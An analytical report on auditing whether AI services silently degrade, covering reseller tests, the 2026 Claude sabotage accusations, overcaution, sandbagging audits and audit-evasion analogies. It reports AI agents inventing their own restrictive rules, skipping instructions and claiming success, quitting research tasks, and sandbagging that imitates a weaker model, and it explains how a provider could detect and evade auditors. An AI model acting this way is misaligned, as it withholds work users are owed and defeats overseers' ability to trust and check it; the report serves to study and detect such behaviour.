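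Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, cut the cost further with five simple prompts that have the model choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have favourites, and these differ from model to model. The auditor asks the trusted model each question 1,000 times and the reseller 50 times, compares the answers with a chi-squared test, and combines the five p-values:

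T = average of tan[π × (½ − p)]

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one of 0.0001 adds about 3,183. One very low p-value is therefore enough to make the combined p-value low. If four questions give 0.5 and one gives 0.0001, the combined p-value is 0.0005.

More than 99.5 percent of the decisions were correct for four claimed models, each tested against 16 possible served models. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The reference answers cost up to $0.96 more, but later audits can reuse them. The test is very sensitive to settings. The real GPT-6 Sol failed every audit when the researchers gave it a persona or a long irrelevant text to read first. The test also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest level, so a reseller could pass it while cutting the reasoning customers had paid for.

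### Auditing reasoning effort without a reference

The audit of reasoning effort that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026 compares a service with itself, so it needs no trusted copy. The auditor sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort level the customer pays for and once at a lower level. The betting rule described earlier certifies the service once the answers requested at the paid level have beaten the others often enough.

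The puzzles have to be hard enough that the model begins to fail at low effort but still succeeds at high effort. One puzzle uses the game of Nim, in which players take stones from heaps and whoever takes the last stone wins. The model has to find a winning first move, and a program checks it. More or larger heaps make the puzzle harder.

To test the method, the researchers built their own reseller. The method certified every honest service, but also 3.7 percent of the downgraded ones. They also showed that response times are poor evidence because a reseller can add a delay. Gemini 3 Flash took 34.1 seconds at full effort and 7.6 seconds when downgraded, but an added delay raised the downgraded time to 31.6 seconds. The content-based test still detected the downgrade.

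Of 89 audits of seven commercial resellers, 69 ended in certification. The researchers classed nine of the other 20 as downgrades and 11 as "upgrades", in which the reseller ran low-effort requests at higher effort. Upgrades can be profitable when customers pay by the token. One reseller that upgraded requests charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as another that followed the effort setting.

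These labels are less reliable than the certificates. The method labelled one reseller's GPT-6.1 Sol a downgrade when it scored 0.90 at high effort and 0.70 at low effort, and labelled another reseller's an upgrade when it scored 0.90 and 0.72. Both still showed a sizeable gap between the settings. The gap also changes from date to date on an honest channel, as it did for Claude Sonnet 5, so some of the failures may come from changes the developer made.

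The method worked on 20 of 27 models, but not on the strongest. Each certificate cost $0.001 to $3.70. GPT-6 Astra solved the hardest puzzles even at low effort, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that auditing Claude Fable 5.2 would cost more than $10. They argue that users of such models lose little from a downgrade on tasks like these, though the loss may be larger in writing or analysis, which a program can't easily score.

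### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of a service with its own earlier answers. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. Many users already believed that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, and took the study as proof.

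AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study had measured behaviour, meaning what a model does with a particular prompt, which can change while the model's abilities stay the same. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". On that evidence, neither model could tell primes from composites, and the apparent collapse came from testing only primes.

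The figures of 84.0 and 51.1 percent come from a revised version of the study with 500 primes and 500 composites, so the March model still did better on a balanced test, probably because many of the composites were easy to spot. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from a range where more than half of the composites are even, whereas the critics had removed every number with a factor below 30. The March model could apparently rule out the easy composites and guess "prime" for the rest.

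The June model had also stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt told it to reason step by step, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, the length of "[No]". The study's programming result had a similar weakness, because the June model added ordinary text around its code and the researchers had checked only whether the whole reply would run as a program.

GPT-3.5, however, improved on prime numbers from 49.6 to 76.2 percent, and GPT-4 got better at questions that combine several facts. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general. The study does show that an update can break a prompt that used to work. AI as Normal Technology accepted that this can feel much the same to users as a loss of ability. Such a change isn't silent degradation in the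 strict sense, though, because it affects everyone all the time and so has no trigger.

### What a public tracker can miss

Public trackers repeat the same tests on a service and watch for changes. Gao and colleagues mention Artificial Analysis, which monitors how accurately different companies' APIs answer short questions. Zhang and colleagues describe Folkbench, which compares resellers with the official API and treats a discrepancy as a warning.

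A series of daily scores always goes up and down, and change-point detection is a way to find the date, if any, when the average shifted. A common version, called CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far scores fall below normal:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + μ − xₜ − k)

Here μ is the normal score, *xₜ* is today's score and *k* is a small allowance for chance variation. Good scores bring the total back towards zero, and the tracker raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

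Suppose a model normally solves 80 percent of 200 daily tasks, the allowance is 2.5 points and the limit is 12. If the score drops to 75 and stays there, the total grows by 2.5 a day and passes the limit on the fifth day. A drop of three points would take more than two weeks on average to detect, because it barely exceeds the allowance. Lowering the allowance or the limit would speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

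A tracker can also miss a rare fault, because such a fault barely moves the daily average. A tracker that uses the API won't detect a change to an app, and one that starts a new conversation for each task won't detect a problem that appears only in old conversations. Anthropic has had faults of all three kinds.

### Users noticed before Anthropic did

In August 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse, and many suspected that Anthropic was saving money. On 9 September the company confirmed that bugs had affected some answers and denied lowering quality on purpose (Willison, 2025). On 12 September, Anthropic said in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the causes. A full post-mortem followed on 17 September.

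InfoQ (2025) summarises the three overlapping faults. Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. A setup mistake on another group of servers corrupted some answers from Opus and Sonnet. A fault in the software that prepares models for Google's chips affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted missing the problems for too long.

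Users' reports conflicted partly because users had received different service. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary, about 30 percent of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong servers, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. The same fault never affected more than 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud. Two careful auditors using different accounts or hosts could have reached opposite conclusions, both correct for the service they had tested. When the routing fault began on 5 August, it affected only 0.8 percent of requests, too few for most trackers to detect.

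The users were right that answers had become worse, but they had no good evidence about the reason. Anthropic denied their main theory, writing in a passage Willison quotes that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders could not check this, but a bug that affected some platforms badly and others barely at all looks more like an accident than a plan to save money.

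Something similar happened with Claude Code in spring 2026, and this time at least one user, Stella Laurenzo, collected detailed evidence. She published an analysis of 6,852 saved session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

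Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Deleted old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
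| 16 to 20 April | Told Claude to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more | Scores on one coding evaluation fell by 3 percent |

The symptoms in Laurenzo's report match these changes well, though InfoQ notes that the post-mortem doesn't confirm every claim she made. She could measure a change because she had records from before it. But saved sessions are not a controlled test, since the work may change from month to month. Anthropic had also changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which could make saved reasoning look shorter than it was.

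All the faults were in the software around the model, as Willison (2026) points out, so users who blamed the model were mistaken. Anthropic says the API was unaffected, so a tracker that used only the API would have found nothing. The company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first either. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction to give shorter replies, and the 3 percent drop appeared only when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations. Going by the CUSUM example, a public tracker would probably have taken longer to detect the drop than the four days the instruction lasted.

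Anthropic wrote in the same post, "We never intentionally degrade our models." The change in reasoning effort seems to partly contradict this statement, because the company knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results and chose it to make Claude Code faster. But it told users about the change in the product and let them switch back, so that change was not silent. Less than seven weeks after the post, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a limit that it deliberately hid from users.

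### Putting the trigger in the probe

The identity tests, as their designers used them, would not have found that limit. An auditor could ask Fable 5 to choose a colour thousands of times, and the classifier would have no reason to flag any of the requests, so the normal model would answer every one and pass. Fang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem with resellers, which may choose models by the content of a request and so treat ordinary traffic differently from the audit. If a provider weakens answers only on certain subjects, harmless probes will always receive its normal answers.

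To remedy this, the auditor can include the suspected trigger in the probe. How well this works depends on whether the auditor can find a reference that the trigger does not affect.

| Test | Reference it would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of text samples (Gao and colleagues) | Answers to the same triggering prompts from an unrestricted copy, or from before the limit | Detects a difference but not whether answers are worse |
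| Ranks under a local copy (Zhu and colleagues) | Published weights | Can't test closed models such as Claude |
| Obscure facts (Fang and colleagues) | The same service's answers to the same questions without the trigger | Misses changes that leave factual recall intact |
| Favourite choices (Miao and colleagues) | The same service's choices after a neutral text of equal length | The added text may itself change the choices |
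| Reasoning effort (Zhang and colleagues) | The same service at two effort levels, with and without the trigger | Detects only a loss of reasoning |

For open models, the first two tests need little change. An auditor can send questions about Tibet or about training language models to a commercial host and compare the answers with those from the published weights. This would reveal what the host had added, but not a bias already in the weights.

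Outsiders usually can't get the reference for a closed model. For example, the public never had an unrestricted version of Fable 5 to sample, either before or after Anthropic made the limit visible.

Obscure facts are more promising because the correct answers are the same with or without the trigger. A sentence about language models in front of a trivia question might not set off a classifier, so the auditor should put the trivia inside a real request. For example, a message could ask for help with a training job on 64 chips and end with ten questions about obscure facts. The control message would be the same length and end with the same questions, but ask for help with a weather simulation instead. If the service secretly sent the whole training request to an older model, that model would answer the trivia too.

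Fang and colleagues compared four models and found that each repeated its own answers to such questions 84 to 93 percent of the time, while the other models matched those answers only 44 to 79 percent of the time. A few dozen messages could therefore be enough to reveal a hidden switch to another model. They would be much less useful for detecting a steering vector or an add-on that weakened the model's engineering advice without affecting its memory for facts.

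The reasoning test can work the same way, with a puzzle in place of the trivia. Suppose high effort beats low effort in 40 of 50 untied pairs when the puzzle follows the weather request, but in only 26 of 50 when it follows the training request. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so the service may be capping its reasoning on the training requests. But the training request might use up more of a model's reasoning on any service, so the auditor would also have to run both versions on other companies' models.

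## From a measured difference to its cause

Suppose the puzzle test showed that Claude reasoned worse whenever a request was about training a model. The auditor could publish the gap but not yet explain it. The cause might be a limit set by Anthropic, a bug, a side effect of Claude's training or the wording of the requests. In November 2026, users who had measured much less immediately accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging machine-learning work.

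### The accusations and Anthropic's answer

The dispute began on 24 November with a post on X by Pietro Schirano, who runs the start-up MagicPath and was once an Anthropic contractor. He wrote that Claude models used for research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage", and released DoNotSabotage, an add-on that passes such work to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon. The post had nearly 3 million views within four days, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026).

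A developer known as Astropulse, who works on AI pixel art, then posted pictures from two image models. The model built with Claude's help had trained for 24,000 steps, but its pictures looked worse than those from the model built with Gemini Neon, which had trained for only 4,000. A Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), lists problems that a review found in Claude's code. Claude had frozen the part of the model that handles text, although Astropulse had told it not to. It had also ignored an instruction to store the numerical versions of the captions, so the program recalculated them at every step. The program also repeated a procedure called gradient accumulation four to six times per step, which slowed the training. Astropulse later had Gemini Neon audit other projects, and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched" and that removing its changes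 made the software run 1.6 times faster.

Jake Kozloski, founder of the matchmaking company Keeper.AI, said that Claude had secretly added rules to the company's attraction model that ignored users' skin colour preferences, and had deliberately broken a model for estimating IQ. He accused Anthropic of imposing its ideology on paying customers' products, a different motive from holding back a competitor.

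Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied on X on 28 November that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work", though it sometimes makes mistakes that other agents might find. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), Arbus also called the hidden limit of June a mistake that Anthropic had reversed, and blamed some of the alarm on screenshots of the outdated system card. Fable 5.2 also had a limit, which Anthropic had announced at launch. But Arbus thought many of the reports looked like "overcaution", Anthropic's name for Claude's tendency to keep following rules it has made up for itself during long tasks. Arbus added that this also happens outside machine learning, and with Opus 5.5, which did not have the limiting training.

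Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, answered that it is sabotage to quietly do worse work on tasks that compete with the provider's business, but not to refuse them openly. The distinction is fair, but it adds no evidence about what Claude had done.

### One run for each model

Astropulse compared one project built with Claude and one built with Gemini Neon. Without a control pair, such as a second project by each assistant, nobody can tell how much of the gap between the two projects was luck. Even a reliable gap would only show that Gemini Neon is better at building image models. To find silent degradation, an auditor has to compare Claude's work on image models with its work in other circumstances.

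The number of steps is also a poor measure. In each step, a training program processes a batch of examples and adjusts the model once, and a batch may hold eight pictures or 800. Gradient accumulation is a standard way to imitate a large batch on a chip with little memory. The program processes several small batches, adds up the corrections and applies them together. A step with four to six passes would therefore be slower by design, but it would cover more pictures. Many programmers choose this setting on purpose, though Claude may still have chosen badly for this project.

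Two of the instructions may also have conflicted. If Astropulse wanted the whole text encoder (the part that turns a caption into numbers) to keep learning, its output would change and any stored caption encodings would soon be out of date. Claude could have followed both instructions if only the layers after the encoder were supposed to learn. An auditor would need to see the exact wording before counting both as violations.

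In ordinary work, AI agents often skip instructions and then report success. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, researchers took a finished reorganisation of real software, removed one check, and gave the result to coding agents with a log of the session that had supposedly written and approved it. When the original work had only moved code, the agents restored the missing check in all 36 sessions. When it was a 2,782-line rewrite, they restored it in 8 of 74 sessions across 12 models. Agents that missed the omission often declared the work complete. A developer who was told this and later found that the check was missing could easily take it for deceit.

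Hidden faults are just as common in the specialised code that machine-learning researchers need, such as GPU kernels, which are small programs that each tell a graphics chip how to carry out one calculation. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, rechecked 2,638 machine-written kernels that another system had accepted as correct and found 39.5 percent broken. Some returned an ordinary number where the right answer was infinity or undefined, and others failed when the size of the input changed. With error rates like that, anyone who searches an AI-written training project for damage will probably find some.

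A fairer test would use one written specification for an image model, with ten requirements that a script can check, including the two Astropulse said Claude ignored. Claude would build the model in 20 fresh sessions from the same starting files, and every image model would train on the same number of pictures. In 20 other sessions, Claude would write a program of similar size unrelated to AI, such as a simulation of heat moving through a building. That program would have ten similar requirements, for instance to store values that never change. Gemini Neon and GPT-6 Astra would do both jobs too, and people would rate the pictures without knowing which assistant had built which model.

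If Claude met 60 percent of the requirements for the image model and 85 percent for the heat simulation, while the other assistants met about 80 percent of both, something about machine learning would be making Claude's work worse. If all three assistants did worse on the image model, the image model would be the harder job.

Kozloski's complaint would be easier to test, because an auditor can remove the suspected trigger by changing one word. The auditor could ask Claude for a filter based on skin colour in half of the sessions and on hair colour in the rest. If Claude usually built the hair colour filter as requested and usually left out the skin colour filter, skin colour would be the trigger. The auditor would also have to read Claude's final report in each session, because Kozloski complained of a secret omission, and an omission that Claude announces is a partial refusal.

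### Confessions and accusations

Some users treated Claude's own words as proof. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports Schirano saying that Claude, when confronted, would admit that "it was a mistake" but not explain it. That is not a confession of sabotage, because Arbus also says that Claude makes mistakes.

A fuller confession would hardly be better evidence. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, warned that after a long and disappointing session a model will almost always apologise, even for a good decision, as KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) reports. How much a confession should change an auditor's mind depends on how often the model would confess anyway:

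odds after = odds before × P(confession, if there was sabotage) ÷ P(confession, if there was none)

Suppose a model accused of sabotage confesses 95 percent of the time when it did sabotage the work and 90 percent of the time when it did not. A confession then multiplies the odds of sabotage by about 1.06, so an auditor who had put the chance of sabotage at 10 percent should raise it to 10.5 percent. Auditors can measure the rate of false confessions themselves by accusing Claude of sabotaging code that a person wrote and that passes every test.

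Models also lack most of the information needed to tell whether their answers have been degraded. When a user asks Claude why it froze part of a network an hour ago, Claude writes a plausible explanation based on the conversation. It has no record of how its training shaped that choice, and it cannot observe a classifier or router outside it. For the same reasons, a denial from Claude would not rule out degradation by Anthropic.

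An accusation from a rival model has other weaknesses. If a user asks Gemini Neon to look for sabotage, it will probably report the faults it finds as sabotage, because careless and malicious code can be identical. It may also be harsher on code it did not write. According to assay, the study *Self-Attribution Bias* found that AI monitors tend to trust their own earlier work more than a teammate's.

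A blind review would show how far to trust a model that flags another model's files as sabotaged. The auditor would mix Claude's files with files from Gemini, GPT-6 and human programmers, remove anything that identifies the author, and have several models flag the sabotaged files. If Gemini flagged eight of ten Claude files and seven of ten of its own, its results would be almost no evidence that Claude had sabotaged anything.

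The 1.6-fold speed-up is better evidence than any model's opinion, because anyone with the code can time it. But most software gets faster when a capable programmer looks through it for waste. A good control would be to have Claude go through Gemini's projects in the same way. A similar speed-up would suggest that a second look helps regardless of who wrote the code.

### The first controlled test

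Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran a better experiment within days. In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), Du gave Claude Code the same tasks in three versions. The plain version didn't mention what would happen to Claude Code's work. The second included a statement that its code would become training data for a new model, and the third added that no human would review the output.

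The study used two kinds of task. KernelBench requires a GPU kernel that replaces part of a program written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning toolkit. A session passed only if the kernel compiled, gave correct results on new random inputs and ran faster than PyTorch. In the other task, Claude Code had to find and fix a planted bug in nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Claude's own account of its work did not count towards either score. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, considers this the most useful part of the study.

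In Du's first kernel results, a time limit made slower work look like failure. The pass rate on eight tasks fell from 92 percent with no added statement to 69 percent with the full one, which seemed to support the accusers. But Du had stopped every session after 20 minutes, and 39 percent of the sessions with the full statement ran out of time, compared with 5 percent for the plain task. Seven sessions had saved a kernel before the cutoff, and five of those kernels passed.

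Du then repeated the test on 36 new tasks. The gap shrank to 7 percent, with a confidence interval from 25 percent worse to 11 percent better. In this run, Claude did worse when it learned only that its code would become training data than when it also learned that nobody would check it, which would be odd if a stronger trigger led to worse work.

By early December, Du had extended the study from 295 sessions to 855, raised the time limit to 60 minutes and added a fourth version, in which a staff engineer would review every line and sign it off by name. Zafar reports that about nine in ten kernels now passed in every version, and that Claude Code fixed the nanoGPT bug in all 162 sessions. Claude still took 25 percent longer and 22 percent more turns in the version where nobody would review code meant for training. It was slightly faster with a staff engineer reviewing than with the plain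 task, though that difference may be due to chance.

The extra turns look more like additional checking than sabotage. In both versions the code was going to train a new model, and Claude took longer only when no person would review it. An auditor could test this explanation by telling Claude that nobody would review a payroll program. More turns cost more money, so users can end up slightly worse off even when the work is careful and equally good.

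Du's results are good evidence that these statements do not make Claude Opus 5.5 much worse at these tasks, but much weaker evidence about the wider accusation. Every version of every task, including the plain one, was machine-learning work, so a rule triggered by the code itself would have affected them all equally. Du did not test Fable 5.2 or any other company's model. The scoring could also hide a moderate loss, because a kernel passes whether it barely beats PyTorch or runs three times as fast. Claude always fixed the nanoGPT bug, so a slightly weakened Claude might have fixed it every time too.

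The sessions were also short. The typical nanoGPT repair took about a minute and a half, whereas the overcaution that Arbus described builds up in long tasks. As a remedy, Arbus suggested asking Claude to list the rules it has made for itself and delete the unnecessary ones. An auditor could test this explanation by applying the remedy in half of a set of long sessions. If overcaution is the cause, the work should improve after the deletions, and the same trouble should appear in long projects unrelated to AI. The auditor would need to judge the work rather than the list, which might be inaccurate, like any other account Claude gives of itself.

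### The limit on Fable 5.2

Anthropic set the limit on Fable 5.2 during training, so it is always present, whereas the June limit applied only to requests that triggered it. According to KIberblick's summary, Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that it had limited progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Fable 5.2 is roughly as good as Opus 5.5 at work such as optimising kernels and improving the design of language models. Anthropic explicitly exempted classical machine-learning research, programming by agents and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models. It also stated that it does not change these skills while the model is running.

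A separate safeguard covers a few subjects, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, and visibly switches users to the older Opus 5. API customers may also get an open refusal with the category "frontier_llm", which Anthropic says harmless machine-learning work can sometimes trigger. When a project suddenly gets worse, it makes sense to check for these notices first, since that takes only a minute.

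The training limit is not silent degradation, because it weakens the skill for everyone, has no trigger, and was disclosed by Anthropic. A customer could still miss the disclosure, because the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends the model for machine-learning research and describes the cybersecurity and biology safeguards but does not mention this limit. Someone who pays for Fable 5.2 to optimise kernels may get no more than Opus 5.5 would have provided.

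Outsiders can check part of what Anthropic says by giving Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same tasks. The two should score about the same on kernel tasks, and Fable 5.2 should keep whatever lead it normally has on ordinary machine-learning projects. If Fable 5.2 fell behind Opus 5.5 at training image models, the limit would probably be affecting more work than Anthropic intended. That could help explain complaints like Astropulse's if the users were working with Fable 5.2, but it could not explain problems with Opus 5.5.

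Nobody outside Anthropic can measure the size of the loss directly, because they have no unlimited Fable 5.2 to compare. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so even a vetted partner with access to Mythos has the limited version. Anthropic may have no full comparison either, since the unlimited model never existed if these skills were held back throughout training.

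Fable 5.2's gains over Opus 5.5 vary too much between subjects for an auditor to reliably estimate from them how much any limit lowered its performance in kernel optimisation. On Anthropic's product page, Fable 5.2 leads by 25.5 points on a robotics test, 15.9 on scientific research tasks and only 3.6 on FrontierCode 2.0. It scores slightly lower than Opus 5.5 on one rating of office work. Without any limit, its lead in kernel optimisation might have been 20 points or nothing.

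According to *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026), the system card also reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of research tests. A model might quit because it lacks the skill, because it judges the experiment pointless or because its training discourages the work. The rate for Opus 5.5 on the same tests and the results of the tests that Mythos 5.2 did finish would help distinguish these explanations.

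Quitting can also make an average misleading. Suppose Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 both succeed at 30 percent of all tasks, but Opus 5.5 attempts every task and Mythos 5.2 attempts only 37 percent. Mythos 5.2 would then succeed at 81 percent of the tasks it attempts, and would be far more capable than it seemed. An auditor should therefore report how often a model attempts tasks as well as how often it succeeds.

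### Six causes of the same mistake

Astropulse's frozen text component could have come about in at least six ways:

- **Provider rule.** Anthropic, or software acting for it, flagged the project and weakened the work.
- **Training side effect.** Claude had learned to freeze that component by habit, perhaps because many published projects do, or a limit on some other skill had spread.
- **The model's own choice.** Claude could have followed the instruction but did otherwise, because of what it took the situation to be. Overcaution belongs here, for example if Claude had made itself a rule against changing a component that already worked.
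- **Fault.** The software around Claude lost the instruction, much as the bug of spring 2026 deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning.
- **The user's instructions.** An old project file still told Claude to keep the component frozen.
- **Chance.** Claude usually follows this instruction and happened not to this time.

Each pair of causes predicts something different, although some of the differences are hard to observe.

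| Causes to separate | Helpful observation | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, or any of the others | With chance alone, the gap disappears when the auditor repeats the test on new tasks | Too few repetitions |
| The user's instructions, or a provider rule, side effect, choice or fault | Without the old files and notes, a problem caused by them goes away. With them, other companies' models make the same mistake | Removing the files may also make the task easier |
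| Fault, or provider rule | A fault often harms unrelated subjects on the same server or date. A rule's effects depend on the subject or the user | A faulty classifier produces both patterns |
| Fault, or training side effect | A fault can come and go, or affect only one host, while the model stays the same | The provider may update a model without renaming it |
| Fault, or the model's choice | A new explanation of what the work is for can change a choice but should not affect a fault | The explanation may make the task clearer |
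| Provider rule, or training side effect | A rule outside the model can change overnight or apply only in the app. A side effect is the same everywhere | A provider may apply one rule everywhere and never change it |
| Provider rule, or the model's choice | Suspicious words in an irrelevant place, such as a file name, may set off a classifier but should not change the choice of a model that understands the context | A good classifier understands context too |
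| Training side effect, or the model's choice | A model that is choosing to do worse can recover its full skill with little or no further training | Training can also teach a skill the model never had |

Chance and the user's instructions are the easiest causes to rule out, so an auditor should start with them. For most of the November complaints, nobody had publicly ruled out even these two.

A measured difference may have more than one cause. For example, a long instruction file might contain a warning about data loss, Claude might turn the warning into a strict rule because its training rewards caution, and a fault might then drop the message in which the user withdrew the warning. Removing any one of these causes could fix the problem, so the auditor could report that each contributed but would be wrong to call any of them the sole cause.

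### Telling a choice from a weakness

The last pair in the table is the hardest to separate, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest to test how well auditors could do it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which then performed below their ability under certain conditions. The other team had to identify those models, and could question all five from outside, examine their internal workings or train them further.

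The auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models, which underperform on purpose, from weak ones. Questioning from outside failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one. A crude sandbagger is easy to spot because it might get half of the easy questions and half of the hard ones wrong, whereas a weak model gets most easy questions right and most hard ones wrong. But a sandbagger that copies a weak model's answers gets the same questions wrong, so its scores can't be used to distinguish it from the weak model. Access to the models' internals did not make the auditors' verdicts reliable either.

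Further training was the most effective way to recover the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, while prompts that urged a model to do its best did not work reliably. Training also improved some of the honest models, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would have misclassified them. The method is therefore better for finding out what a model can do than for showing that it was sandbagging.

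The contest was easier than an audit of Claude because the organisers knew which models were sandbagging and could check the auditors' answers, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can check a verdict on Fable 5.2. But one team was also deliberately trying to fool the other, which made the contest harder. A side effect of training is unlikely to imitate a weaker model so carefully, and an outside auditor might notice that the errors it causes are in odd places.

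The same training method could help show how Fable 5.2 came to be limited. Anthropic may have left examples of kernel optimisation out of the training, or it may have taught the model to do worse at a skill it already had. If training on a few demonstrations raised Fable 5.2's performance well above Opus 5.5's, but the same demonstrations did little for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 probably already had the skill. An outside auditor would need Anthropic's permission to train the model this way.

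## Auditors who are recognised, and what access and disclosure can add

An auditor who asked Anthropic for permission would also reveal who was testing Claude, and when. An auditor who does not ask may still be recognised, and the provider can then give full answers until the test is over. In that case a paired test would find no difference, because neither arm would have received the service that ordinary users get.

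### Volkswagen and the test bench

Volkswagen did this with diesel cars. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected the test from the steering wheel position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls in full during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars had the software when the US Environmental Protection Agency exposed it in September 2015.

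Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy in 2014, when they fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. Their tests did not establish the cause, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for over a year. It admitted to the software only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

An AI provider has more clues that it is being audited. A careful auditor sends identical prompts within seconds of each other, often from new accounts on a university network. These precautions make the test reliable, but they also make it easier to notice. Providers commonly cache recent prompts to avoid processing them twice, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could use this to evade tests that use unusual prompts. Published test questions are even easier to spot because a program can match them word for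 word.

Recognition can also happen by accident. Fraud-detection software may restrict new accounts, which would give the auditor worse service than other users. Models also sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test.

No public evidence shows that an AI company has lifted a hidden limit for auditors, but evaluators have sometimes judged a different model from the one the public received. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Meta had tuned this version for conversation and labelled it experimental. It ranked near the top, while the version Meta released ranked far lower.

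Meta has also adjusted a service to what investigators were looking for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a search tool for advertisements. Meta noted the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

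### The bouncer problem

A provider can also give a false reason for what it did. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) imagine a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them a false reason, such as that the club does not allow white shoes.

Their proof concerns a service that makes yes or no decisions. Everything the service knows about a person, *x*, consists of permitted features *p*, such as income, and forbidden features, such as sex. The service first makes its real decision, C(x). It then invents a second rule, C′, that uses only permitted features and gives this person the same result:

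C′(p) = C(x)

The service explains C′ and keeps C secret. Half of all possible permitted rules give the required result for any one person, so the service can easily find a suitable one. The explanation will always fit the person's own case when they check it.

Somebody can detect the lie only by comparing cases. If two people have the same permitted features but get different decisions, a forbidden feature caused the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair. They prove that every service that uses forbidden features has at least one such pair, though finding it may require searching every possible input.

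To see how long the search takes in practice, they trained small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers and swapped sensitive features between customers. Swapping sex and marital status changed the decision in 0.27 percent of cases, and swapping four features changed it in 4.25 percent. They estimated that a tester who wanted to be 99 percent confident of finding a changed decision would need 2,555 pairs for the first swap and 160 for the second. The usual formula gives about 1,700 and 107. A bank could block a suspicious applicant long before the tester had tried that many pairs.

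The reasons an AI service gives for a refusal have the same weakness, since one user can't tell whether the stated reason was the real one. Comparing cases is also harder than at the bank. A language model's answers vary by chance, so a single mismatched pair proves nothing.

### A few falsified answers

Regulators often have to give notice of an audit, and Godinot and colleagues calculated how little a company then has to change. Suppose a regulator sends a lender 200 applications from men and 200 from women, and allows their approval rates to differ by five percentage points. The lender's model produces a gap of six points. The smallest number of decisions the lender has to falsify is

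m = (d − ε) × n

where *d* is the true gap, ε the permitted one and *n* the size of the smaller group. Here *m* is 0.01 × 200, so changing two decisions out of 400 is enough to pass.

The regulator can include some applications whose real outcomes it already knows. If the lender cannot tell which ones they are, and there are *k* of them among *N* applications, the chance of catching a falsified decision is

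1 − (1 − m ÷ N)ᵏ

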